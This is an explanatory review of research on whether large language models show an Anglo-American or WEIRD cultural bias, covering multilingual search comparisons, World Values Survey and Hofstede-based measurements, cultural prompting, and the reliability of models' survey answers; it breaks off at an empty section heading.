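# Cultural and linguistic homogeneity in large language models: the evidence for an Anglo-American bias and how it is measured

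## The claim that chatbots speak from an Anglo-American standpoint

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people in many countries ask them about history, religion, politics and everyday life. Critics say that the answers reflect the standpoint of a few rich, mostly English-speaking societies but are presented as neutral. This fault is called Anglo-American bias, meaning a model's tendency to treat the views, values or facts of English-speaking countries, above all the United States and Britain, as the norm. Researchers have looked for it with surveys, quizzes, story prompts and translated questions, but they have not always meant the same thing by it.

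### Buddhism and liberalism in 12 languages

The usual wording of this claim comes from *A "Perspectival" Mirror of the Elephant* (Queenie Luo, Michael Puett and Michael D. Smith, 2023), a study mostly about search engines. Luo, Puett and Smith wanted to know whether people who look up the same complex subject in different languages read the same thing. Luo was a doctoral student at Harvard, Puett was her adviser and a historian of China, and Smith was a Harvard professor of engineering. The title refers to the Hindu fable in which six blind men each touch one part of an elephant and take it for the whole.

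They translated 13 common terms from Buddhism, along with others such as "liberalism", into 12 languages, from English and German to Thai and Nepali. For each term they examined the top 50 Google results, the top 35 YouTube videos and the full Wikipedia article. For ChatGPT, they turned each term into a question by adding "What is" or "Who is", and asked it five times, each time in a new chat window.

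They adapted their central term, language bias, from statistics. A platform has language bias if the language of a query systematically skews the sampling, so that the results misrepresent the topics and views available in the whole body of text. In their illustration, the world's writing on Buddhism covers seven main topics, A to G, and a Google search returns A, B, C and D in English, A, C, E and G in Chinese, and A, B, E and F in Vietnamese. The results of actual searches also differed by language. English searches led to meditation retreats and education channels, Chinese searches to government websites on how monasteries should operate, and a Thai search to a Facebook page on the difference between Buddhism and ghost religion.

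The team asked the 13 February 2023 version of ChatGPT who Amitabha Buddha is. Amitabha is the central buddha of the Pure Land tradition and a popular figure in China. Unlike Google's results, ChatGPT's answers were almost identical whatever the language, and they resembled Google's top results in English. They omitted material prominent in the Chinese results, such as how to chant Amitabha's name. When asked for a Buddhist story about karma, ChatGPT told much the same story each time, but gave the character a Chinese name if the request was in Chinese. Its definition of liberalism did not change with the language either. The team concluded that ChatGPT "presents the Anglo-American perspective as the normative view".

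The version of ChatGPT that Microsoft had meanwhile built into its search engine, Bing, followed Google's pattern. It drew on websites in the language of the question, so it described Buddhism as "a religion and philosophy" in English and "an atheist religion" in Thai. It described liberalism as a political and moral philosophy in English, but in Vietnamese as an ideology that opposes state intervention in personal and economic life.

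These faults are opposites, although the study treats them together. By its definition, language bias is a skew caused by the language of the query. That fits Google and the Bing chatbot, whose answers differed too much from one language to the next. In plain ChatGPT, by contrast, the query language made hardly any difference, and everyone received the same skewed sample. Trying to fix a chatbot's Anglo-American default by adapting it more closely to the user's language can therefore replace that default with a language bias.

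Some terms produced neither fault. In the version of their paper published in the magazine *ACM Queue* in 2024, Luo and colleagues report no perceptible language bias for "automatic differentiation", "Jacobian matrix" and "hidden Markov chain" on any of the four platforms. These terms are recent and precisely defined, and specialists write most of the material about them. A term's age alone can bring in cultural content. Search results for Newton's first law, for example, include historical and cultural discussion.

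The study offers fairly thin evidence about chatbots. The *ACM Queue* article discusses two topics. The longer report adds terms such as Marxism, colonization and Iran, but its detailed chatbot examples concern Buddhism. The study includes a similarity score, which compares the words in two sets of titles and gives rare words more weight, but only for Google and YouTube. For ChatGPT, the judgement "almost identical" rests on expert reading. The form of the question may also have affected the results. Google received a bare term, while ChatGPT received "Who is Amitabha Buddha?", which invites an encyclopaedia entry in any language and may explain some of the missing chanting instructions. Both chatbots date from early 2023, so the findings show that the fault could occur in a form that a careful reader could see, but not how common it is today.

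### Where a default could come from

A program that writes fluent Chinese can still give an English-looking answer. In the Harvard Gazette's *The answer to your search may depend on where you live*, Luo attributed this to training data that is mostly English and to the later stages of development, in which companies had worked on gender and racial bias but had hardly looked at subjects like liberalism.

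The two causes she suspects correspond to the two main stages of training described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In pre-training, a language model predicts the next piece of text in an immense number of examples from across the internet, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal connections whenever it predicts poorly. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but is not yet trained as an assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it on chosen example answers and using human or automated ratings to reward some responses and penalise others. A bias towards one country's views can enter through the text, the examples or the ratings.

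Companies also attach other software to the finished model, such as a web search. This explains the contrast between ChatGPT and Bing in 2023, when ChatGPT answered from what it had learned in training and Bing summarised pages it had just fetched. ChatGPT now has web access too, so its own answers can differ from one another in the same way.

### Four different complaints

"Chatbots have an Anglo-American bias" can mean that a model's default answer, given when the prompt names no country, culture or persona, leans towards certain values, or that certain countries appear too often as the subject or assumed setting. Some critics mean that models have poorer information about other cultures. Others mean that the answers vary too little, whatever their content. People who make one of these complaints often cite evidence for another.

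*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) found that models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi–Chinese developers all gave answers close to those of Western populations on a values survey. The authors suspect that the survey itself produces part of this pattern.

*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models over-represent particular countries. It uses 44 questions whose answers depend on where one lives, such as the emergency phone number or the legal drinking age, asked in 12 languages without naming a place. In languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50% of responses on average across 32 models. Coincidence would account for 26%, since some countries share a drinking age or a phone number with the United States. The 50% includes responses that list several countries, and the excess most often came from models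 adding an irrelevant American answer to a correct local one. Less often, models made the more serious error of telling, for example, an Indonesian about American law instead.

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a paper on variety in LLM output, distinguishes cultural knowledge from the values expressed in a model's answers, and reports that models do better on questions about Western countries than about others. But it also describes social bias as a tendency towards homogeneity and explains this as convergence on Anglocentric identities and values. This conflates homogeneity with Anglo-American bias. A model that gave every user the same Confucian advice would be homogeneous but not Anglo-American.

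*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared a survey of everyday norms in many societies with four LLMs' estimates for the same societies. Across 150 scenarios, the models' estimates differed between societies less than half as much as the survey results did, or 47% to 54% as much after a correction for sampling noise in the survey. The societies were named, so models assuming the wrong society by default cannot explain the low variety in their estimates.

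A model can know a fact about a culture but not use it by default, so it can pass a test of knowledge and still fail a test of its defaults. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is. It answered orange, although pumpkins in Japan are mostly green. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green. They found a similar gap when they gave seven models multiple-choice questions about Turkey, Russia, France and Bengali-speaking culture. Scores were usually more than ten percentage points higher when the question was in English and included the user's country of residence than when it was in the local language and didn't mention the country of residence.

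Naming the country in the prompt corrected a wrong default, but it made the writing of at least some models less varied. Veselovsky and colleagues also had models write short stories from 24 prompts, 30 times each, and measured how similar in meaning the stories were, on a scale where higher means more alike. When the prompt named the country, the score for Google's Gemma 2 27B rose from 0.333 to 0.359, and another model, used as a judge, rated the stories as more stereotypical. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.317 to 0.324, which is about the size of the measurement error.

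All of these models predate 2025. Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated the country-naming exercise with later models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Among models that got more than 70% of answers right, the more accurate ones tended to have a larger share of American answers among their mistakes (a correlation of 0.64). They made fewer mistakes overall, but wrong American answers declined more slowly than other errors.

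### What WEIRD means

Much of the literature on values describes the populations that models resemble as WEIRD, meaning from Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic societies. The label comes from *The Weirdest People in the World?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010), which criticized psychologists for generalizing about humans from studies of such people. The paper cited a count of articles in leading journals from six branches of psychology between 2003 and 2007, in which 68% of the people studied came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialized countries, home to 12% of the world's population. It also reviewed experiments that compared populations, on subjects from visual illusions to fairness and moral reasoning, and found that WEIRD people often gave unusual results compared with the rest of the species.

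The term WEIRD began as a complaint about samples but has since become a way to classify countries, which it does less well. Ghai, in *It's time to reimagine sample diversity and retire the WEIRD dichotomy*, objects that the world does not split neatly into two groups. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* calls the acronym a rhetorical device and finds no justification for scoring countries letter by letter, as some researchers have done. *The "WEIRDEST" Organizations in the World?* avoids the two-group split by giving each country a cultural distance from the United States, based on answers to the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey. The United States scores zero by construction, so this measure is itself centred on one country.

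The main problem with using WEIRD in the debate about chatbots is that the term is broader than Anglo-American. It includes most of Western Europe, and Henrich and colleagues thought Americans differed enough from other Westerners to warrant a separate comparison between the two. A model whose answers resembled those of Swedes would count as WEIRD, but that resemblance would be weak evidence of an American standpoint.

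### Countries and languages as stand-ins for culture

Almost no one in this field measures culture directly. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024) reviewed 90 papers and found that none tried to define the word explicitly. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 375 papers and found that cultural datasets rely more on coarse proxies, such as language or country, than on established social science frameworks.

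Researchers use countries and languages to stand in for cultures mostly for convenience, since opinion surveys publish their results by country and text comes sorted by language. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) explicitly assumes that a language can represent its dominant culture, and that a culture produces most of its records in one dominant language. It also acknowledges weaknesses in this approach, noting that French from France gets more attention than French from Senegal, and that Egyptians may choose to write online in English.

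Mor-Lan and colleagues point out that French is an official language in 29 countries, but in their tests the models' French answers favoured France at the expense of Haiti, Congo and Mali. A good score in French may therefore show only that a model does well on France.

The same problem exists within countries. *Common to Whom?* (Madhusudan, More and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people from five regions of India about everyday customs. All five regions had a settled answer to 132 of the questions, and they agreed with one another on 52 of those (39.4%). That figure is probably too low, because each region had only five respondents and the researchers counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as a disagreement over festive fabrics. But some of the differences are clear. When asked about harvest festival games, the south named the bull-taming sport jallikattu and the centre named kite flying. When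 eight LLMs had to choose among the regional answers with no region given, they picked those of Central and North India 30% to 40% more often than they would have if they had favoured no region. A benchmark that treats India as one culture would miss this preference and might reward it.

People in the same country also disagree with each other. *A New Way to Look at the Data* cites research in which values and personality traits varied 9 to 15 times more within countries than between them. A model's answers can be close to a country's average and still be far from those of most people who live there.

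*Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 benchmarks, the standard test sets that researchers use to compare models, and sorted them by how each treats culture: as facts to recall, preferences to match, something people enact in a particular situation, or a source of stereotypes (the concern of a 2024 UNESCO study of gender, homophobic and racial bias). Most prominent benchmarks test facts or preferences. The recurring flaws it lists include confusing nation states with cultures and using single annotators to represent a whole people. Theaptness of that second concern extends to using five respondents per Indian region. *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) also holds that culture is a process rather than a collection of facts. It argues that much of this research would be better described as localization, which means fitting a system to a particular place and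 its users, with those users taking part in the design and testing.

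## Value surveys and the countries that models resemble

Much of the evidence that language models lean towards the values of rich Western countries comes from opinion surveys written for people. Social scientists have asked people in many countries the same questions about religion, family, politics and trust, often several times. Researchers now also ask language models these questions and look for the countries whose people give the most similar answers.

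### The surveys and the cultural map

The main source is the World Values Survey (WVS), an international project that has surveyed representative samples of adults in almost 100 countries since 1981. The interviews come in waves a few years apart, and the seventh ran from 2017 to 2022. A sister project, the European Values Study, covers Europe with many of the same questions. Researchers call the combined data the Integrated Values Surveys (IVS).

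The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed these data into a two-axis chart, the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, which uses ten questions. Eight cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, petition signing, the importance of God, the justifiability of homosexuality and of abortion, and national pride. For the ninth, people choose the two most important of four national aims: keeping order, giving people more say, fighting rising prices and protecting free speech. For the tenth, they choose up to five qualities that children should learn at home, from a list including independence, religious faith and obedience.

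The vertical axis runs from traditional values at the bottom to secular-rational values at the top. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes it as the importance of religious doctrine in a society. The axis also reflects attitudes to authority and the family. The horizontal axis runs from survival values on the left, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values on the right, which include tolerance, gender equality and taking part in public life. Scandinavian countries are towards the top right, and much of Africa and the Muslim world is towards the bottom left.

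### Placing a model on the map

Tao, Viberg and colleagues applied this map to chatbots in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024), and most later studies of this kind use their procedure. The team first redrew the map from 393,536 survey responses collected between 2005 and 2022. They dropped five countries where a question had no valid answers, which left 107 countries and territories.

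The two axes come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of answers that capture the most variation between people. For instance, someone who considers God very important is also likely to object to abortion, so a single score can reflect part of both answers.

The team then put the ten questions to each model. The prompt began "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question," followed by the question, its answer options and an instruction to reply with only a number or a letter. They set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to zero so that it gave its most likely answer. Because small changes in wording can change an answer, they repeated everything with ten versions of the opening sentence, using phrases such as "typical person" and "world citizen".

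Next, they expressed each answer relative to the human ones, by subtracting the human average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. If people averaged 5 on the ten-point abortion question with a standard deviation of 3, a model's answer of 8 would become +1. They multiplied the ten results by the weights from the human data and added them up, once for each axis. This produced two raw scores, PC1 for survival versus self-expression and PC2 for traditional versus secular. Finally, they converted these to the scale of the published map:

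x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

The model's position is the average of the ten resulting points. The weights come only from people's survey answers, so adding a model to the map does not move any country.

The cultural distance between a model m and a country c is the straight line between their points:

d = √((x_m − x_c)² + (y_m − y_c)²)

A made-up model at (2.0, 0.5) and a made-up country at (0.5, −1.5) are 1.5 apart on the horizontal axis and 2.0 apart on the vertical one. The squares of these differences, 2.25 and 4, add up to 6.25, so the distance is √6.25 = 2.5.

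A single number like this does not show the direction of a disagreement. A country 2.5 units to the model's left on the map and another 2.5 units below it count as equally distant, though their people differ from the model on different subjects. The map's two axes account for more than 70% of the differences between countries on the ten questions, but only 39% of the variation between individuals in Tao and colleagues' data, so the map is much better at distinguishing countries than at describing the people who live in them.

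### Five GPT models and 107 countries

Tao and colleagues tested five models that OpenAI released between May 2020 and May 2024, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. They tested GPT-3 with only one prompt wording because OpenAI withdrew it before they could try others. All five models fell in the region of the English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe, the map's label for a group that includes the Nordic countries and the Netherlands. GPT-4o was closest to Finland (a distance of 0.20) and Andorra (0.21), and farthest from Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00) and Ghana (3.95).

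All five models leaned towards self-expression. They differed on the traditional versus secular axis, with no trend over time. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o gave more secular answers, GPT-4-turbo gave more traditional ones, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 were close to the global average.

The distances in this study give only weak support for an Anglo-American bias, though people often cite it as proof of one. The models' answers were WEIRD, but closer to those of Nordic countries than to those of the United States. GPT-3.5-turbo was closest to Sweden, Norway and Denmark, and GPT-4-turbo to the Netherlands, Switzerland and Iceland. Only GPT-4 had English-speaking countries among its three nearest, with Australia at a distance of 0.86 and New Zealand at 0.98. Neither the United States nor Britain was among the three nearest countries for any of these four models.

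There is also some doubt about what the prompt measures, because it asks the model to answer as an average human being. A model might answer like a Finn because its default answers lean that way, or because it has a poor picture of the average person. These are different faults, and ten multiple-choice answers are not enough to distinguish them.

### Telling the model which country to answer for

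Tao and colleagues then tried cultural prompting, which means telling a model to answer as a person from a named country. For every country on the map, they changed the opening sentence of the prompt to describe an average human being born and living there, then measured the distance between the new answers and that country's actual position.

| Model | Mean distance, no country in the prompt | Mean distance, country in the prompt | Countries that came closer |
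|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

The share of countries whose values a model matched more closely with cultural prompting is a poor measure of how much the prompting helped. GPT-3 has one of the highest shares, but its mean distance fell by only 0.28 because most of the gains were small. GPT-4o improved on fewer countries, but by much more. Its mean distance after prompting was still large at 1.57, about the distance on the map between GPT-4o's default position and Uruguay.

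The average for GPT-4o also includes some extreme cases. When the prompt named the country, the model's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. Switzerland went from 0.45 to 2.48, and Taiwan from 2.40 to 3.94. Naming Finland therefore moved GPT-4o's answers by at least 2.23 units, when they had been almost exactly right before. The default answers had matched Finland by coincidence, and GPT-4o did badly when it had to describe Finns. This is a problem for any study that treats closeness to a country as a sign that the model serves that country well.

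### Longer questionnaires and a different nearest country

Two other studies from 2023 measured resemblance without the map, using far more questions. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT most of the questions in the seventh WVS wave, collecting 1,000 answers to each. They compared these with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations on 262 variables. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, New Zealand, Great Britain, Australia and Germany. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest.

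For each nation, they also calculated how strongly GPT's answers correlated with people's average answers across all the variables. They then compared these correlations with a published scale of how much each nation's culture differs from that of the United States. Across the 49 nations with a score, GPT resembled people less the more their culture differed from American culture (r = −0.70, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The resemblance correlated even more strongly with income per head and with the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy (r = 0.85 for both). These results fit a lean towards rich countries at least as well as a lean towards America.

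Atari and colleagues also tested GPT on a task that doesn't involve opinions, choosing which two of three words go together. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", people in WEIRD societies tend to pair hair with beard, which belong to the same category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, which is used on it. On 20 such triads, GPT's choices were most like those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

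Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, worked at Anthropic and tested one of the company's own models. They assembled a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions called GlobalOpinionQA, with 353 from the WVS and the rest from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Instead of taking one answer, they recorded the probability that the model gave to each option. They compared these probabilities with the share of people in each country who chose it:

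similarity = average over all questions of (1 − JSD)

Jensen-Shannon distance (JSD) measures the gap between two sets of percentages. It is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. By this measure, the model's answers were most similar to those from the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

The model's answers were closest to those of Americans, but still not very close. One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, but 41.2% of Americans chose it, along with 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians. The model put nearly all its probability on one answer, while people within a country held a range of opinions. Atari and colleagues found something similar. On two of the main dimensions of variation in their data, GPT was an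 outlier compared with every national sample.

When Durmus and colleagues asked a model how someone from a particular country would respond, its answers moved towards those of people in that country, sometimes much too far. About 31% of both Russians and Americans called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when asked about Russians. When asked about Russians, it also gave "morally acceptable" a probability of only 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians chose it. In a written answer, it cited traditional Russian family values and Orthodox Christianity, which makes its response look more like a stereotype than an estimate.

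The choice of survey questions affects which country's values are closest to a model's. The closest is usually a Nordic country or a neighbour on the map's ten questions, but the United States on sets of hundreds of questions. Uruguay ties for first place in one study and is fairly far from the models in another. The studies tested different models, so the questions may not explain all of these differences. The studies agree that models lean broadly towards the values of rich, liberal societies, but agree much less on whether that lean is centred on the United States.

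### Simulated countries that bunch together

Cultural prompting can also fail by making countries too much alike. Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, found this with a questionnaire by Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who described national cultures on six dimensions. These are power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism, masculinity (competition and achievement over care and modesty), uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. Four questions feed into each dimension, which makes 24 in all:

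score = λ₁(Q₁ − Q₂) + λ₂(Q₃ − Q₄) + C

The Qs are the answers, the λs are fixed weights, and the constant C moves the result into a convenient range. The team rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 100.

In one study, researchers told ten models, five American and five Chinese, all from 2024 or earlier, to play an average person from each of 20 countries, in each of 20 languages. The real countries differ widely on Hofstede's dimensions, but the simulated ones had nearly the same scores, close to the middle of the scale on almost every dimension.

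This result is homogeneity because the models placed their simulated Egypt and Indonesia in the middle of the scale, together with nearly all the other simulated countries. A Western lean alone would have put the two near the real scores of Western countries.

Because the models' answers bunch near the global average, a simple accuracy score favors countries that are close to it. India appeared to be the best-represented country only for this reason. Sukiennik and colleagues therefore used a deviation ratio, which divides each country's distance from the global average by the models' error for that country. For a country whose scores are 20 points from the average, the ratio is 2 if a model misses them by 10 points and 1 if it misses by 20.

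The United States scored 1.99, far ahead of Germany (1.13) and Japan (1.03). China scored 0.87, and Bangladesh came last with 0.59. Under the formula, a program that ignored the country and always returned the global average would score exactly 1. Fifteen of the 20 countries scored below that, which means the models described them less accurately than the global average would have.

The ratio favours unusual countries, because the same error counts for less when a country is far from the average. But this does not fully explain the American result. Among the other 19 countries, the models' errors grew steadily with distance from the average, as one would expect if every simulation ended up in the middle. The United States is far from the average, yet the models still got it about right, so they showed both bunching and an American advantage.

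Hofstede's formula may account for some of the bunching. It uses the differences between answers, so a model that answered "very important" to every question would score C on every dimension, whatever the country. Repeating one safe answer would therefore look like a belief that all cultures are moderate. However, the comparison of everyday norms in the previous section, which did not use this formula, also found too little variety between societies.

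### Naming the country to newer models

By 2026 the bunching had shrunk, at least on the cultural map. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) put the map's questions about 40 countries to four newer models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash. They asked each model what percentage of a population would choose each answer, instead of asking it to play one average person. They also weighted the map's questions equally, so distances on their map are on a much smaller scale than in Tao and colleagues' work, and the average country is 0.40 from the centre.

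When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 away from the countries' real positions. A point at the centre of the map would have been closer on average. Naming the country cut the distance by 61% to 71%, to between 0.15 for Gemini and 0.24 for Qwen, compared with a 35% reduction for GPT-4o in 2024. The later study covered fewer countries and used a different kind of prompt, so the larger reduction cannot be attributed entirely to newer models.

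Daryani and colleagues checked for bunching by calculating the ratio of the simulated countries' spread to the real countries' spread along each axis, where 1 means an equal spread. In five of eight cases, the ratio did not differ significantly from 1. Claude showed the clearest bunching, with a ratio of 0.65 on the axis from traditional to secular values, and Qwen had a ratio of 0.77 on the axis from survival to self-expression. Qwen, GPT and Claude also made countries look slightly more self-expressive than they are. The errors were smallest for Iran (0.09) and largest for Thailand (0.40), and four of the five countries with the largest errors were in East and Southeast Asia.

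Some evidence suggests that differences between countries also exist inside the models. *The Culture Within* (2026) compares the internal representations of 43 countries in versions of three open-weight model families, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Countries with similar representations tended to have similar WVS answers. The correlations were 0.34 for Llama, 0.28 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, compared with 0.25 for geographical distance, so only Qwen's was much higher than the correlation for distance.

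A model's answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 WVS questions to four models and mentioned a country in one of three ways. They told the model that the user came from that country, told it to answer as a person from there, or asked it to predict how such a person would answer. They measured the gap between the model's answers and people's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, by how far the answers would have to move along the answer scale to match. When no country was mentioned, the gap was between 0.31 and 0.37. The table shows how much each method reduced it.

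| Model | User's country | Answer as a person from there | Predict a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Prediction worked better than role-play for every model except Claude. This suggests that Tao and colleagues' role-play prompt understated how much models can report about other countries. It also helps explain why Daryani and colleagues got better results by asking for percentages, which is close to a prediction task. The least helpful method was telling the model where the user lives, which is the closest to what an ordinary chatbot might learn about someone.

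Even the largest of these gains close only about a fifth of the gap. One reason is that each model gave a single answer per question, which can never match a population that disagrees. The gains also depend on the subject. Wedgwood and colleagues found the largest improvements on religion, gender roles and work, and much smaller ones on trust in institutions and on democracy. Much of the cultural map covers religion, sexual morality and authority, and it leaves out trust in institutions, so it tests cultural prompting on the subjects where it works best.

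When a prompt names a country, the model's answers can also reflect that country's older values. Daryani and colleagues compared the models' answers with earlier survey waves and found that the best match was on average 4.5 years (Gemini) to 7 years (Claude) older than the latest survey. Adding the year to the prompt made almost no difference. In ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models reproduced 45% to 68% of the change. In six other countries, including India, Japan and Jordan, values had changed direction, and the models reproduced the reversal with at least half of the real change in only four of 24 attempts.

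### The default in newer models

Newer models still lean the same way when the prompt names no country. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* ran a replication with 12 models. All ten that gave enough answers to be placed on the map fell in its self-expression half, although their exact positions were unstable.

Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, tried to shift this default without mentioning a country. They had five open-weight models, including Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, answer the ten questions as members of 234 occupations. The answers for most fields of work stayed on the self-expression side of the map, with a dense cluster around Protestant Europe. Answers given as accountants and security analysts moved towards the Confucian countries, and those given as police and military officers moved towards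 the middle of the map. Hardly any occupation came close to the African-Islamic countries. Of all the fields, religious work came closest to the English-speaking countries, which are more traditional than Protestant Europe.

The evidence is mixed, but most of it suggests that models built in China do not lean towards Chinese culture. The Chinese models that Sukiennik and colleagues tested matched American culture more closely than they matched Chinese culture, and more closely than the American models did. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) compared Google's Gemma 3, the Polish model Bielik and the Chinese model Qwen3-4B with WVS respondents of different ages, sexes and levels of education. No model did best on its home country, and Qwen's answers for Chinese people were the least accurate of any pairing of model and country. This may be because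 Qwen was by far the smallest of the three models.

*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) scores models on Hofstede's six dimensions using debate statements instead of his questionnaire. By this method, Qwen closely matched Chinese values on all six. DeepSeek, also a Chinese model, did not match them, scoring as low as the United States on power distance and highest of the models tested on indulgence. Since the two Chinese models differed this much, a developer's nationality is not much help in predicting a model's values.

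While the studies above compare models with countries, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares them with types of people. It sorts WVS respondents into five groups by their basic values, such as security, power and independence. Current models came closest to the smallest group, the 10.5% of respondents who are strongly oriented towards power and also place a high value on making their own choices. The largest group, with 37.1%, values independent thought and new experience, and is most concentrated in the English-speaking countries and East Asia. By this measure, the models' closest match is not the group most associated with the English-speaking world.

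## How far a model's survey answers can be trusted

Studies that place a model culturally near Finland or the United States assume that its survey answers reflect something lasting about it, as a person's would. But models can give contradictory answers when a researcher only rephrases a question. Several teams have therefore repeated the surveys with small changes in form to see which findings hold.

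### Three assumptions

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, identify three assumptions behind this kind of research. Stability means that a model's resemblance to a culture doesn't depend on the form of the question. Extrapolability means that a model that agrees with a culture on a few issues will agree with it on others. Steerability means that a prompt can make a model answer as people from a particular culture would. Khan and colleagues tested all three assumptions on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

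To test whether the answers were stable, they varied the format of survey questions without changing their meaning. They used 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a set assembled by Durmus and colleagues, each with four ordered answers and results for 15 countries. They asked each question with the options in one order, such as from "very important" to "not at all important", and then in reverse. They also varied whether the model had to reply with an option's number or its words.

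To judge the size of the effects, the team converted all answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114. The two format changes often shifted a model's answers by more than that, so reversing a list could change the answers by more than a country typically differs from the average of all 15.

This benchmark is strict because each country's figure averages many people who disagree, so the countries lie close together. A model picks one of four options, and moving to the next option changes its answer by 0.33. It would exceed 0.114 by moving one step in the same direction on just over a third of the questions. The comparison is still fair to the survey studies because they compare models with the same kind of national averages.

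Khan and colleagues also looked for values that a model might show without being asked about them. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs in pairs at opposite ends of one of Hofstede's dimensions, such as one letter with an individualist tone and one with a collectivist tone. The models then rated 100 pairs for each dimension. The team varied whether the letters were shown together or separately, whether the scale had four, five or six points, whether the model played a hiring manager, job applicant or career coach, and whether it was asked for reasons. The table shows how much each change affected the ratings, and an asterisk marks statistically significant effects.

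| Dimension | Together or separately | Length of scale | Role | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.043 | 0.069* | 0.293* | 0.178 |
| Indulgence | 0.168* | 0.088* | 0.064 | 0.487* |
| Long-term orientation | 0.053 | 0.067* | 0.367* | 0.770* |
| Masculinity | 0.076* | 0.031 | 0.088 | 0.283* |
| Power distance | 0.025 | 0.046* | 0.106 | 0.015 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.102* | 0.043* | 0.338* | 0.298 |

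The changes with the largest effects are also the least superficial. A model that writes out its reasons can draw on them when it chooses a rating, and a career coach might sensibly prefer a different letter than a hiring manager would. The purely formal changes, in the first two columns, had effects of 0.168 or less. The hiring task is therefore weaker evidence of random answers than the reversed lists are.

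To test extrapolability, the team divided 65 countries among the five models and had each model answer Hofstede's 24 questions as people from its assigned countries. A program then grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, and again by their scores on every smaller combination. Groups based on only a few dimensions matched the six-dimension groups little better than chance. Real survey scores from the 65 countries gave the same result, so a handful of questions is a poor guide to the rest of a culture even when people answer them. This is a reason to be careful with the Inglehart-Welzel map, which reduces ten questions to two axes.

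In the steerability test, the models answered the 180 questions as typical people from each of the 15 countries. On average, a model's answers were 6.14 times as far from a country's answers as two countries' answers were from each other. A prompt tuned automatically on half of the questions and their human answers reduced the ratio to 1.94. Khan and colleagues conclude that people from another country are a better stand-in for a population than a model is. But this compares country averages with a model's single answers, and a single Japanese respondent would probably also be further from the Japanese average than the British average is. Daryani and colleagues, who asked newer models for percentages instead of one person's answer, found that naming the country helped much more.

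### Noise on the cultural map

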